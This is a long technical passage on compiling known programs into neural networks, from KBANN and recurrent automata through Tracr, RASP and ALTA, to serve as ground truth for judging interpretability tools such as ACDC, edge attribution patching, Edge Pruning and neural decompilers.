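Here σ is the sigmoid function, Sⱼ is the current activation of neuron j, and Iₖ is 1 for the current symbol and 0 for the others. The bias bᵢ is −H/2 for every neuron, where H sets the strength of the inserted rules. To insert the transition from "even" to "odd" on reading a 1, the experimenter sets the weight from the combination of "even" and 1 to H for the "odd" neuron and −H for the "even" neuron. If the network is in the "even" state and reads a 1, the "odd" neuron's total input is H − H/2 = H/2, so it becomes active, while the "even" neuron's is −H − H/2 = −3H/2, so it becomes inactive.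 A separate output neuron indicates whether the network accepts the string.

Activations can fade from step to step, as they do from level to level in a KBANN network. Suppose a neuron must stay active through its connection to itself, despite weak signals from other neurons. With H = 4, KBANN's usual weight, an activation of 1 falls to 0.88, then 0.82, then 0.78, and gradually approaches 0.5, where the network's states become indistinguishable. With H = 6.4, it settles near 0.95.

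Omlin and Giles tested this on a randomly generated automaton with 100 states. They inserted it into a network at different strengths (H) and gave the network 1,000 random strings, each 1,000 symbols long. The network made no mistakes once H was above 6.3. They also proved that a finite H is enough for any automaton of this kind and for strings of any length. Because they calculated the weights and did not train the network afterwards, its mechanism was known exactly. But they built it to classify long strings reliably, not to test an extraction method.

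Omlin and Giles's closest parallel to the MONKS experiment did involve training. In *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks* (1996), they randomly generated a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid. They inserted rules into a network, including some that were not in the grammar, and trained it to recognise valid strings. They then extracted an automaton from the network and compared the extracted rules with the inserted ones. The trained networks had kept the correct rules and corrected the wrong ones. Comparing the rules themselves was more direct than counting conditions. But the grammar still defined the correct answers for the task, and an extracted automaton could match it better than the network did.

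Omlin and Giles (1996) ran into the same problem in a separate study of extraction. They trained networks from random weights to recognise strings defined by a known ten-state automaton. To extract an automaton, they divided the range of possible activations into regions, treated each region as a state and recorded which region each symbol led to. Different divisions produced different automata from the same network. They chose the smallest automaton that agreed with all the training strings, and it classified new strings more accurately than the network did.

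Choosing an automaton in this way favours one that solves the task, whether or not the network works the same way. Trained recurrent networks often become less accurate on long strings because their activations drift away from the values that represent each state. An automaton's states cannot drift, so even the correct ten-state automaton would not reproduce this loss of accuracy.

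## How does Tracr compile a program into a transformer?

Omlin and Giles could calculate a recurrent network's weights from an automaton because both read one symbol at a time and update a state. A transformer processes every position in a sequence at once, so an automaton describes it poorly. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language in which each operation corresponds to a part of a transformer. They could work out from a RASP program how many layers and attention heads a transformer would need to run it, but they left calculating the weights outside the scope of their paper. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that calculates those weights.

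### The RASP language

The basic unit of RASP is the sequence operation, a function that takes the input and returns a sequence of the same length. Two are built in, `tokens` and `indices`. For the input "hello", `tokens` returns the letters and `indices` returns their positions, 0 to 4.

Programmers build new sequence operations from existing ones. An elementwise operation works on each position separately, so multiplying `indices` by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. Two other operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions. `select` compares every position with every other and produces a grid of yes-or-no answers, called a selector. For each position, `aggregate` averages the values marked "yes" in that position's row. To reverse "hey", a program selects for each position the one equally far from the other end, then aggregates the tokens. Each row has only one "yes", so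 the average is the selected letter, and the result is "yeh".

| RASP | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence operation | Holds one value at each position | Contents of the residual stream |
| Elementwise operation | Computes a new value at each position | MLP layer |
| `select` | Decides which positions to read from | Attention pattern, set by W_QK |
| `aggregate` | Averages the values at those positions | What the head moves, set by W_OV |
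| `selector_width` | Counts the "yes" answers in each row | Attention head followed by an MLP layer |

RASP has no loops that run for longer on some inputs than on others, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers.

### Six steps from program to weights

Tracr labels each variable in a program as categorical or numerical. A categorical variable has one dimension of the residual stream for each value it can take, with a 1 in the dimension for its current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable has a single dimension, which holds the number itself. The compiler then works in six steps:

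1. Trace the program into a graph. Every operation becomes a node, with `tokens` and `indices` at the start and the program's output at the end.
2. Infer which values each variable can take. The vocabulary and the maximum input length are both finite, so the list is finite too. Tracr uses simple rules that never miss a possible value but sometimes include one that never occurs.
3. Translate each node into a block. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. An MLP block for categorical variables is a lookup table, while one for numerical variables divides the input range into small intervals and approximates the function.
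4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after everything it depends on. Tracr bases this on the longest path from the input to each node, and the resulting model sometimes has more layers than it needs.
5. Build the residual stream by giving each variable its own subspace, at right angles to all the others. The variable keeps this space through every layer, even if only one layer uses it.
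6. Assemble the weight matrices. Tracr merges blocks that share a layer and splits W_QK and W_OV into the separate query, key, value and output matrices of a standard transformer.

Tracr translates a RASP program into an intermediate language called Craft before producing the final weights. Every dimension in Craft has a label, such as "the token is a" or "the position is 1", and these labels later form part of the answer key.

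### Counting with frac_prevs

Lindner and colleagues' main example, `frac_prevs`, computes the fraction of tokens up to and including each position that are "x". The program has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the variables take these values:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
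| Positions that `prevs` selects | first | first two | first three | all four |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled transformer has four layers, two of which do nothing. Tracr's models always begin with an attention layer and alternate between attention and MLP layers. The program starts with an elementwise operation, so the first attention layer adds nothing to the residual stream. The first MLP layer computes `is_x`, and a head in the second attention layer averages it to produce `frac_prevs`. The last MLP layer does nothing because `frac_prevs` is the program's output.

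The residual stream has 14 dimensions, and 12 of them hold the input. These include dimensions for the possible tokens and positions, one for the beginning-of-sequence token, and one that is always 1, which MLP layers can use as a bias. The other two dimensions hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

The attention head turns the yes-or-no answers of `prevs` into weights. Tracr gives a score of 1 to every position the head should read and 0 to the rest, except that in this head the beginning marker gets ½. It then multiplies the scores by 100 before the softmax. At the letter "c", the first three letters have scores of 100, the marker has 50 and the final "x" has 0. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so each of the first three letters gets a weight of almost exactly one-third. The marker's weight is smaller by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Averaging the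 `is_x` values 1, 0 and 0 gives 1/3.

The marker matters when a selector has a row with no "yes" in it. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to some position. No other position in that row scores above 0, so the head attends to the marker, which scores 50.

### Sorting

Lindner and colleagues' second example sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, the program counts how many others in the list are smaller, which gives its position in the sorted list, counting from 0. In the list 4, 1, 3, two numbers are smaller than 4, none is smaller than 1, and one is smaller than 3, so the numbers belong at positions 2, 0 and 1. In the accompanying description, the program counts only smaller numbers, which gives the right positions. The published code uses "less than or equal to", which would also count the number itself and shift every target by one place.

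The first attention layer and the first MLP layer do the counting together. The head reads equally from the marker and from every smaller number, but only the marker contributes a value, which is 1. If there are w smaller numbers, the head's output is:

x = 1 / (1 + w)

For the number 4, this is 1/3. The MLP layer inverts the formula by computing w = 1/x − 1, which gives 2. A head in the second attention layer then moves each number to its target position, and the last MLP layer does nothing.

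Two equal numbers would have the same target position and leave the next one empty, so a second version breaks ties by adding to each number a small multiple of its position.

A transformer that learns to sort may use a different method from a hand-written program. Weiss and colleagues' sorting program needs two layers, according to their analysis, but when they trained transformers with a single layer, average accuracy fell only from 99.8 to 99.0 per cent. The single-layer networks spread their attention fairly evenly, which suggested to Weiss and colleagues that the networks counted how often each token appeared and used the counts to produce the sorted list.

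### What Tracr cannot compile

Most language models rescale the residual stream at every layer, a step called layer normalisation. Tracr leaves this step out because rescaling would change any variable stored as the size of a number, such as `frac_prevs`.

Attention heads can compare only categorical variables, although the values they average may be numerical. In the sorting program, the second head compares target positions with actual positions, so the target position must be encoded with one dimension for each possible position. A head that moves a categorical value must read from only one position at a time, because averaging two categories does not produce a valid category.

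RASP lets programmers combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not", but Tracr does not, except in simple cases where both selectors compare the same variables. An attention head can handle "and" by adding the scores from two selectors. A position that satisfies both scores 2 and any other position scores at most 1, so the softmax selects the positions that satisfy both. Addition fails for "or" because positions that satisfy one selector should count as much as those that satisfy both. Once the scores are multiplied by 100, they become 100 and 200, and the softmax gives almost no weight to the positions that score 100. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in general, no other attention matrix solves this when the two selectors use separate variables.

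The programmer can work around the problem by creating a combined variable with one value for every pair of values. If the two original variables have ten values each, the combined variable has 100. The compiled model also needs an extra MLP block to compute the pairs, so one selector no longer corresponds to one head. Lindner and colleagues chose not to automate the workaround, partly for that reason.

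A compiled model is also limited by its finite vocabulary and input length. The sorting program can sort lists of any length, but its transformer works only up to the maximum that the programmer sets. Tracr also can't express degrees of preference among possible next words, as language models can, because RASP's attention is all or nothing and its outputs are definite values. Lindner and colleagues still compiled programs for every task that Weiss and colleagues had described, after rewriting a few of the programs.

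### From compiled model to answer key

Compilation produces a list of the program's variables, along with the dimensions that hold each one and the component that computes it. It also shows which variables each component reads. A researcher can test several kinds of tool against this information. For example, if a tool places a variable's first appearance after the second layer, the researcher can check the list to see whether that is correct.

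Circuit discovery needs a list of true and false edges. A researcher can derive one as follows:

1. Choose the nodes, usually the input, every attention head, every MLP layer and the output.
2. List the variables that each node writes to the residual stream.
3. List the variables that each later node reads.
4. Mark an edge as true if the first node writes something that the second reads, and mark every other possible edge as false.

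In `frac_prevs`, there are six nodes if each attention layer has one head, and 15 possible edges from an earlier node to a later one. Only four are true:

| True edge | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Input to first MLP layer | The tokens |
| Input to second attention head | The positions and the beginning marker |
| First MLP layer to second attention head | `is_x` |
| Second attention head to output | `frac_prevs` |

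The other 11 edges are false, including all those that touch the two idle layers. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used labels of this kind to score discovery methods on two compiled models, one that computes the proportion of "x" tokens and one that reverses a list. They treated the task as classifying each edge as in the circuit or not.

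The ground-truth circuit depends on the choice of nodes. Conmy and colleagues point out that a graph can also separate a head's queries, keys and values, or treat individual neurons as nodes. If the second head of `frac_prevs` is split into three nodes, the input's edges to the query and key belong to the circuit, but its edge to the value does not, because the value comes from `is_x`. A graph with one node per MLP layer does not separate unrelated elementwise operations that Tracr puts in the same layer. Gupta and colleagues use whole heads and MLP layers as the nodes of their Tracr circuits.

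Some ablations may also fail to detect a true edge in the program. The edge from the input to the second head of `frac_prevs` carries only positions and the marker, which are the same for every four-letter input. Resample ablation with another four-letter input therefore changes nothing, and a method that relied on it would wrongly reject the edge. Zero ablation would detect the edge. Without position information, the head would attend equally to the marker and all four letters, and the output on "x a c x" would be 2/5 at every position. A researcher who scores a method against the program's edges should check which edges the chosen ablation can detect.

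Even if the labels are removed before a test, the variables can be easy to find because Tracr aligns them with individual dimensions. In `frac_prevs`, for example, anyone who looks at the activations can spot a dimension that is 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream, which spreads each variable across many dimensions without changing what the model computes.

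### KBANN's units and Tracr's subspaces

In a KBANN network, the unit for a conclusion both applied the rule and held the result. Tracr separates these two roles. An MLP layer or attention head computes a variable's value and writes it to the variable's subspace.

A KBANN unit can represent only a true-or-false statement, so a feature such as head shape in the MONKS problems needs three units, one each for round, square and octagonal. A categorical variable in Tracr would similarly use one dimension for each shape, with exactly one active. Unlike a KBANN unit, the variable has a value at every position in the sequence, and attention heads can move that value between positions.

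A Tracr model also follows its source program more closely than a KBANN network follows its rules. In a KBANN network, activations could fade from one level to the next. Tracr uses a large multiplier to make attention almost exactly all or nothing, so such errors barely build up in attention heads, although MLP blocks for numerical variables are still approximations. Tracr does not train the model after compiling it, so its labels cannot drift. It also does not need KBANN's small random numbers and spare connections, which is one reason its weights look so unlike a trained network's.

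### More programs to compile

A benchmark needs many compiled models, but RASP programs are slow to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 programs and their compiled transformers in *TracrBench*. They asked a version of GPT-4 to write each program, found 49 of the results correct and wrote the other 72 by hand. Most of the 121 programs use three to ten RASP functions, but the longest uses 43. The largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

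Every program had to run without errors, match a hand-written Python function on 1,000 inputs and pass Tracr's built-in validator. It then had to compile, and the resulting transformer had to give the right answers on the same 1,000 inputs. The last check is necessary because Tracr does not convert every working RASP program into an equivalent transformer. These checks compare only outputs, so the claim that the transformer also follows the program's steps depends on how the compiler works.

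Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend their collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because it is small and its models' weights are so unlike trained ones. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated a much larger set of about 533,000 programs by combining RASP functions at random. They used it to train a model that turns weights back into code. Random programs rarely implement a useful algorithm.

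Thurnherr and Riesen also note that two different programs may compile to the same weights. Suppose one program takes the absolute value of a count and another replaces negative counts with 0. A count is never negative, so both operations produce the same lookup table. No tool could determine from the weights which operation the programmer wrote, so either answer should count as correct.

### ALTA's rules and loops

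Tracr's lookup tables grow quickly when an operation depends on several variables. To check whether five letters form one of 1,000 listed words, an MLP layer would need a full table with an entry for every combination of letters, 26⁵ or nearly 12 million. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later language and compiler that would need only 1,000 rules, one for each word.

ALTA compiles each rule into an MLP hidden unit that is active when all the rule's conditions hold. This unit resembles KBANN's "and" unit, although its result still goes into a variable's own subspace. Shaw and colleagues wrote one program that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, yet the compiled MLP needs fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions.

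ALTA also supports loops, because its transformers use the same weights in every layer. A program that checks whether a string has an odd number of 1s can work from left to right, updating one position per layer. The input 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1 after the first layer and 1, 1, 0 after the second. The final 0 means the number of 1s is even. The transformer can stop as soon as every position is done, so the number of layers depends on the input. The command program needs up to 512 layers for its longest examples.

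Shaw and colleagues mainly used ALTA to study which algorithms transformers can represent and learn, and they mention testing interpretability tools as a possible future use. Their theory is also relevant to training a compiled model further. They call a set of rules minimal for some training examples if removing any rule or condition would change an output on those examples. When the rules are not minimal, some of the compiled weights can change without affecting the model's output on any training example, so further training may alter a planted rule that those examples never use.

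Researchers have also begun to plant mechanisms without a compiler. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models receive a game's description and source code, and write the weights of a network that plays it. One such network has 20,486 weights, only 815 of which are nonzero. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) also turns explanations into weights with no intermediate language. The game-playing networks come with design notes that describe a role for the hidden units, but nothing guarantees that the notes match the weights, whereas Tracr derives its labels and weights from the same program. A researcher who wanted to use one of the game-playing networks as a planted ground truth would first have to check the notes by hand.

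## How well do current methods recover a compiled circuit or program?

A compiled transformer provides two kinds of ground truth, its circuit and its source program. Circuit discovery methods try to recover the circuit, usually from the model, a set of inputs that produce the behaviour, and a corrupted version of each input that changes the detail the task depends on. They ablate an edge by replacing its value with zero or with its value on the corrupted input. The methods differ mainly in how they choose which edges to remove.

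### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) to automate a search that researchers had been doing by hand. It starts with the whole computation graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a threshold, τ.
2. Starting at the output node, remove one incoming edge and run the model.
3. Measure how far the model's answers now are from the original ones. If removing the edge has increased this distance by less than τ, leave it out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
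4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the node before it, and continue back to the input.

For language models, the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For compiled models, whose outputs are definite values, Conmy and colleagues used the Euclidean distance between outputs.

On `frac_prevs` with zero ablation, ACDC would keep exactly the four true edges. It would first test the five edges into the output and keep only the one from the second attention head. It would then keep that head's edges from the input and the first MLP layer, and finally the edge from the input to that MLP layer.

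ACDC keeps its earlier removals in place as it tests each edge, which matters when two parts of a network can substitute for each other. On a unanimous ballot, removing either hidden unit of the committee network lowers the output from 0.99 to 0.82, but removing both lowers it to 0.12. If the threshold were a fall of 0.2, a method that tested the units separately would discard both, since removing either one lowers the output by only 0.17. ACDC would discard the first but keep the second, because removing the second as well would lower the output by a further 0.70. It would still recover only half the mechanism, and which half would depend on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one experiment.

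ACDC also needs a separate run of the model for every edge. The version of GPT-2 that Conmy and colleagues studied has about 32,000 edges. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) counted 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters. They judged that ACDC would take too much computation at that size.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

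Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates what removing each edge would do without actually removing it. Seth and colleagues give the score of an edge from component u to component v as:

score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u)ᵀ ∂L/∂x_v

Here x_u is the output of u on the original input, x′_u is its output on the corrupted input, and L measures performance on the task. The gradient ∂L/∂x_v is the slope of L as the input to v changes. Multiplying the change in u's output by this slope gives the estimated effect. Backpropagation computes the slopes for all edges together, so the number of runs does not grow with the number of edges.

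The estimate is poor where the slope changes quickly. On the committee's unanimous ballot, the output unit is at 0.99, where the sigmoid is almost flat. From the slope there, the estimate is that zeroing H1 would lower the output by about 0.02, but the output actually falls by 0.17.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) takes the slope at several points between the corrupted and original values and uses the average:

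score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u)ᵀ (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂x_v, with the slope measured k/m of the way along the path, for k = 1 to m

The estimate for H1 rises to 0.13 with five steps and approaches 0.17 with more. Researchers use different paths. Seth and colleagues vary the input to v, whereas Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, vary the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the network.

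EAP can work especially poorly on compiled models. In `frac_prevs`, the edge from the input to the second attention head carries the positions. Slightly weakening this signal lowers the attention scores of all the selected letters equally, so the head's attention weights stay the same and the slope is zero. EAP with zero ablation would therefore give this true edge a score of zero, even though removing it completely does change the output. The failure is worse if L is the squared distance from the model's original output, because L is then at its minimum on the original input, which makes every slope and every EAP score zero.

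EAP and EAP-IG also score each edge with all the others in place, so they can miss mechanisms that back each other up. Wu and Barez describe three ways to build a circuit from these scores: keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges, keep every edge above a threshold, or start at the output and repeatedly add influential edges that lead into the circuit so far.

### Learning which parts to keep

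A third approach gives each part of the model a mask, a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts the masks by gradient descent. A mask of 1 keeps the part's original activation, a mask of 0 replaces it with the corrupted one, and values in between mix the two. Training rewards masks that preserve the model's answers and penalises those that keep many parts. After training, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

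Subnetwork probing puts masks on nodes. Cao, Sanh and Rush designed it to find parts of a network that hold linguistic information, and Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuit discovery. They count every edge between two surviving nodes as part of the circuit, so the result can include false edges even when the nodes are exactly right. For example, the circuit in `frac_prevs` has four nodes and six possible edges between them, but only four of those edges are true.

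Edge Pruning, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues introduce, puts a mask on every edge. The input to component i becomes:

input to i = Σ [z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j]

The sum runs over all earlier components j. Component j's original output is y_j, its corrupted output is ỹ_j, and z_ji is the mask on the edge from j to i. A normal transformer adds all the outputs together in the residual stream, so it cannot mask one component's output for only one later component. Edge Pruning keeps the outputs separate in a list, which takes more memory.

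An edge is either in a circuit or not, so masks with intermediate values would be a problem. Bhaskar and colleagues draw each mask from a distribution that extends slightly below 0 and above 1, then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so many masks end up at exactly 0 or 1. They also found it hard to produce very small circuits with edge masks alone. Adding a mask for each component's whole output let the method remove many edges at once.

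Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three kinds of method on GPT-2's indirect-object task, using 200 examples and circuits that left out about 96.6 per cent of the edges. EAP took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours. The KL divergence between the circuit's answers and the full model's was 3.47 for EAP, 0.92 for ACDC and 0.25 for Edge Pruning, where lower is better. This measures how well each circuit reproduces GPT-2's answers, but testing whether a method has found the right edges requires a known correct circuit for comparison.

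### Scoring a circuit against the answer key

The usual score is the edge AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a method ranks ten candidate edges, three of them true, and places the true ones first, second and fifth. There are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a true edge and a false one. The first two edges each rank above all seven false edges, and the fifth ranks above five of them, so the method orders 19 of the 21 pairs correctly, an AUROC of about 0.90. Random ordering would average 0.5.

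ACDC returns a set of edges instead of a ranking, so researchers run it at many thresholds. For each threshold, they plot the share of true edges found against the share of false edges included, and the AUROC is the area under the curve. Conmy and colleagues joined the points pessimistically, which in effect counts a pair of one true and one false edge as wrong if no threshold separates them. Under this convention, a method that could return only the whole graph or nothing would score 0 instead of the usual 0.5. A very low score can therefore mean that the method failed to separate true edges from false ones, rather than that it ranked them in reverse.

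AUROC can be misleading when true edges are rare. If a method ranks the only ten true edges 101st to 110th among 10,000 candidates, each true edge ranks above 9,890 of the 9,990 false ones, so the AUROC is 0.99. But a researcher who kept the top 110 edges to capture the whole circuit would have a graph in which 100 edges, or 91 per cent, were false.

Average precision makes the problem visible. For each true edge in the list, it takes the share of edges up to and including it that are true, then averages those shares. In the ten-edge example, this is the average of 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, or 0.87. In the large example, it is 0.05. Tan and colleagues report both measures.

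True edges make up 4 of the 15 edges in the compiled model `frac_prevs`, but a much smaller share in language models. Conmy and colleagues' version of the manually identified circuit for indirect object identification contains 1,041 of GPT-2's roughly 32,000 edges, and their circuit for predicting a later year contains 262. The same AUROC can therefore correspond to a much less accurate circuit in a language model than in a compiled model.

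### Early tests on two compiled programs

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scores on unmodified Tracr models for two programs, `frac_prevs` and one that reverses a list. They adapted the head importance scores to rank components with a gradient estimate much like EAP's. They used a more detailed graph than the six-node one above, with 10 true edges for `frac_prevs` and 15 for list reversal.

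| Method | `frac_prevs`, corrupted inputs | Reversing a list, corrupted inputs | `frac_prevs`, zero ablation | Reversing a list, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.525 | 0.193 | 0.829 | 0.801 |
| Head importance scores | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.679 | 0.577 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation but did badly on both with corrupted inputs. The paper's main text says that ACDC beat both other methods at recovering the list-reversing circuit, but the corrupted-input results table contradicts this, with 0.200 for ACDC and 0.577 for head importance scores.

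Zero ablation suits Tracr models unusually well. Idle components already write zeros to the residual stream, so zeroing their output changes nothing. The remaining false edges carry variables that the receiving component does not use. Removing any false edge therefore leaves the model's output unchanged, and Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC found the right circuit at any threshold above zero.

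Replacing an input's activations with those from another input in the set leaves position information unchanged, a difficulty that zero ablation avoids. Conmy and colleagues used this kind of replacement, so they also had to scramble the position information. When using resample ablation on `frac_prevs`, Miller and colleagues instead removed from the ground-truth circuit the edge that carries only positions.

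Zero ablation worked best on the compiled models but did worse than corrupted inputs on three language-model tasks. ACDC's AUROC fell from 0.869 with corrupted inputs to 0.539 with zero ablation on the indirect-object circuit, from 0.853 to 0.701 on the later-year task, and from 0.982 to 0.906 on a task about completing Python documentation. The answer keys for these tasks come from human analysis and may contain mistakes, as Conmy and colleagues acknowledge.

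With zero ablation, subnetwork probing separated true nodes from false ones perfectly on both programs, but its edge scores were only about 0.8. False edges between true nodes, like the two in `frac_prevs`, would produce this kind of gap.

Bhaskar and colleagues later tested Edge Pruning on the same two programs, also with zero ablation, and it recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC had already done so under the same ablation, so the test could not show which method was better. Bhaskar and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments used corrupted inputs instead of zero ablation, so the perfect scores come from a different setting.

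Edge Pruning was also tuned separately for each program. The `frac_prevs` run used 720 training steps. For the list-reversing program, it was easy to apply too much or too little pressure towards a small circuit, and using 6,000 steps and different targets solved the problem. Knowing the correct circuit makes it easy to recognise when there are too many or too few edges, but a researcher studying an ordinary model would have to choose these settings without that check.

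### Testing the circuit itself

A compiled circuit can also test the criteria that researchers use to judge circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three statistical tests for a circuit that someone has already found:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on the task about as often as it scores lower.
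- Independence: after removing the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge.

An edge in the original circuit fails the minimality test if removing it changes the score no more than removing an irrelevant edge usually does. This baseline is estimated by adding random paths to the circuit, assuming that they are unnecessary, and measuring the effect of removing an edge from them. The test also adjusts for the number of edges tested, since a large circuit has more chances to fail by accident.

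The known circuits of the same two Tracr programs passed all three tests. Circuits that researchers had found in trained language models did less well:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
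| Giving a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Tracr results show that the tests can accept a correct circuit, but it is harder to tell whether they reject incorrect ones. The language-model circuits may have failed because they are wrong, or because trained networks spread a task across more components than these criteria allow. Shi and colleagues found that removing 20 per cent of the edges from two of the circuits had little effect, which suggests that at least those two contained unnecessary parts. Testing deliberately altered versions of the Tracr circuits would have been a clearer check, because the experimenters would have known that each one was wrong.

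Passing these tests is also limited evidence that a circuit is good. The null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit meets the criterion, so a bad circuit could pass if the test uses too few examples. A circuit could also pass the equivalence test by doing better than the model on half the inputs and worse on the other half, without reproducing the model's answers on any of them.

Two methods have already solved the two small programs, which leaves little room to compare newer methods on them. Gupta and colleagues, and later Tan and colleagues, compared methods on transformers trained to contain known circuits. In 2026, two methods that Tan and colleagues developed had median edge AUROCs of about 0.95 on such models.

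### From weights back to code

A circuit shows which components pass information to each other, but not what they compute. The absolute-value program and the one that replaces negative numbers with 0 could have identical circuits but give different outputs for a negative input. Recovering the source program is a harder test, and closer to what KBANN's extraction methods were designed to do.

Thurnherr and Riesen used their roughly 533,000 random programs to train a neural network, the decompiler, for this task. Their generator started each program with a pool containing only `tokens` and `indices`. At each step, it picked a RASP function, filled in its arguments from the pool and a fixed list of small functions, and added the result to the pool. It picked each function about as often as it occurs in hand-written programs. Later in the process, it also removed variables from the pool after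 using them, until only the program's output was left.

Programs were discarded if Tracr could not compile them correctly or took too long to compile them. The remaining programs have 5 to 12 lines and compile to transformers with 8 to 42 weight matrices.

The decompiler works much like Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, but it takes weight matrices as input instead of sound. Each input token encodes one matrix, along with its shape, its place in the transformer and its role, such as query or key. The decompiler generates the program one token at a time. Every line has four tokens, one for the function and three for its inputs, with a blank for any unused input.

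Thurnherr and Riesen tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In the first, the decompiler predicted each token after seeing the correct source code up to that point. In the second, it saw only the tokens it had already written:

| Result | Correct earlier code supplied | Decompiler's own earlier code |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the source | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Same outputs as the source | 41% | 73% |

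The second column is the realistic one, because a researcher examining an unknown model would not have its source code. The paper's abstract reports the better figure from each column, more than 30 per cent identical and more than 70 per cent with the same outputs. No single way of running the decompiler achieved both.

The gap between 26 and 73 per cent means that nearly half the recovered programs behaved like the source but had different code. Some of these differences may not matter, since two programs can compile to the same weights. In other cases, the recovered program could use a different procedure to get the same answers. Comparing outputs cannot separate the two cases, but compiling each recovered program and comparing its weights with the original's could. Identical weights would show that the decompiler had described the model correctly, even if its code differed from the programmer's.

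Many of the random programs also behave alike. In a sample of 10,000, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, and about 5 per cent had exactly the same code as another. A new test program is probably more likely than that to have an exact duplicate in the training set, which contains 533,000 programs. Thurnherr and Riesen generated the test programs separately, but they do not report removing those that also appeared in training. Some of the programs that the decompiler recovered exactly may therefore have been in its training data.

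### Learning the compiler's habits

The test programs also came from the same generator and compiler as the training programs. Tracr always translates a given operation in the same way, stores variables in separate dimensions and leaves most weights at zero. A decompiler can learn which numbers in which matrix correspond to which line of code, without learning anything that applies to transformers from another source. It can also learn patterns in the generator's programs, such as which functions are common and how long programs tend to be.

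Lindner and colleagues suggested rotating the residual stream to disguise compiled models, and doing so here would help distinguish these possibilities. If the decompiler's accuracy fell sharply, the decompiler must have been relying on Tracr's layout. ALTA models would be a harder test, because ALTA arranges the same kinds of operation differently. MofN similarly depended on the clustered weights of KBANN networks.

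Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that trained weights are dense and unstructured compared with compiled ones. Their decompiler is about a thousand times as large as the models it decompiles, and they say this would rule out using it on today's large transformers unless the ratio came down considerably. Even when it succeeds, a person may need several minutes to work out what a 12-line program does. As a next step, they suggest adapting the decompiler to compressed Tracr models, in which gradient descent has set some of the matrices.

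## Can a known circuit be kept in weights that look trained?

ACDC's perfect scores on Tracr models depended on components outside the circuit writing exactly zero, which doesn't happen in ordinary transformers. Gupta and colleagues criticize compiled models as unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero and the task uses only a small part of the network. They also note that compiled models have no superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that features share directions. A researcher who tunes a discovery method on such models may be tuning it to these peculiarities.

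More realistic weights have to come from training, but training can change a planted mechanism, as it did in KBANN's networks. Lindner and colleagues limited such changes by training a single matrix and freezing everything else. Gupta's group trained a new transformer and penalised it whenever a component did not perform its assigned function.

### Compressing a compiled model

A Tracr model gives every variable its own dimensions, so its residual stream is wider than it needs to be. Lindner and colleagues compress the stream from D dimensions to a smaller number, d, using one matrix W with D rows and d columns. Each component's output passes through W on its way into the stream, and each component reads the stream through Wᵀ, the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Gradient descent adjusts only W, to minimise the average over inputs of:

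loss = L_out + Σ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

L_out is the error in the model's final output. In the second term, hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original model and ĥᵢ is that layer's output after compression, so W also has to preserve the intermediate steps.

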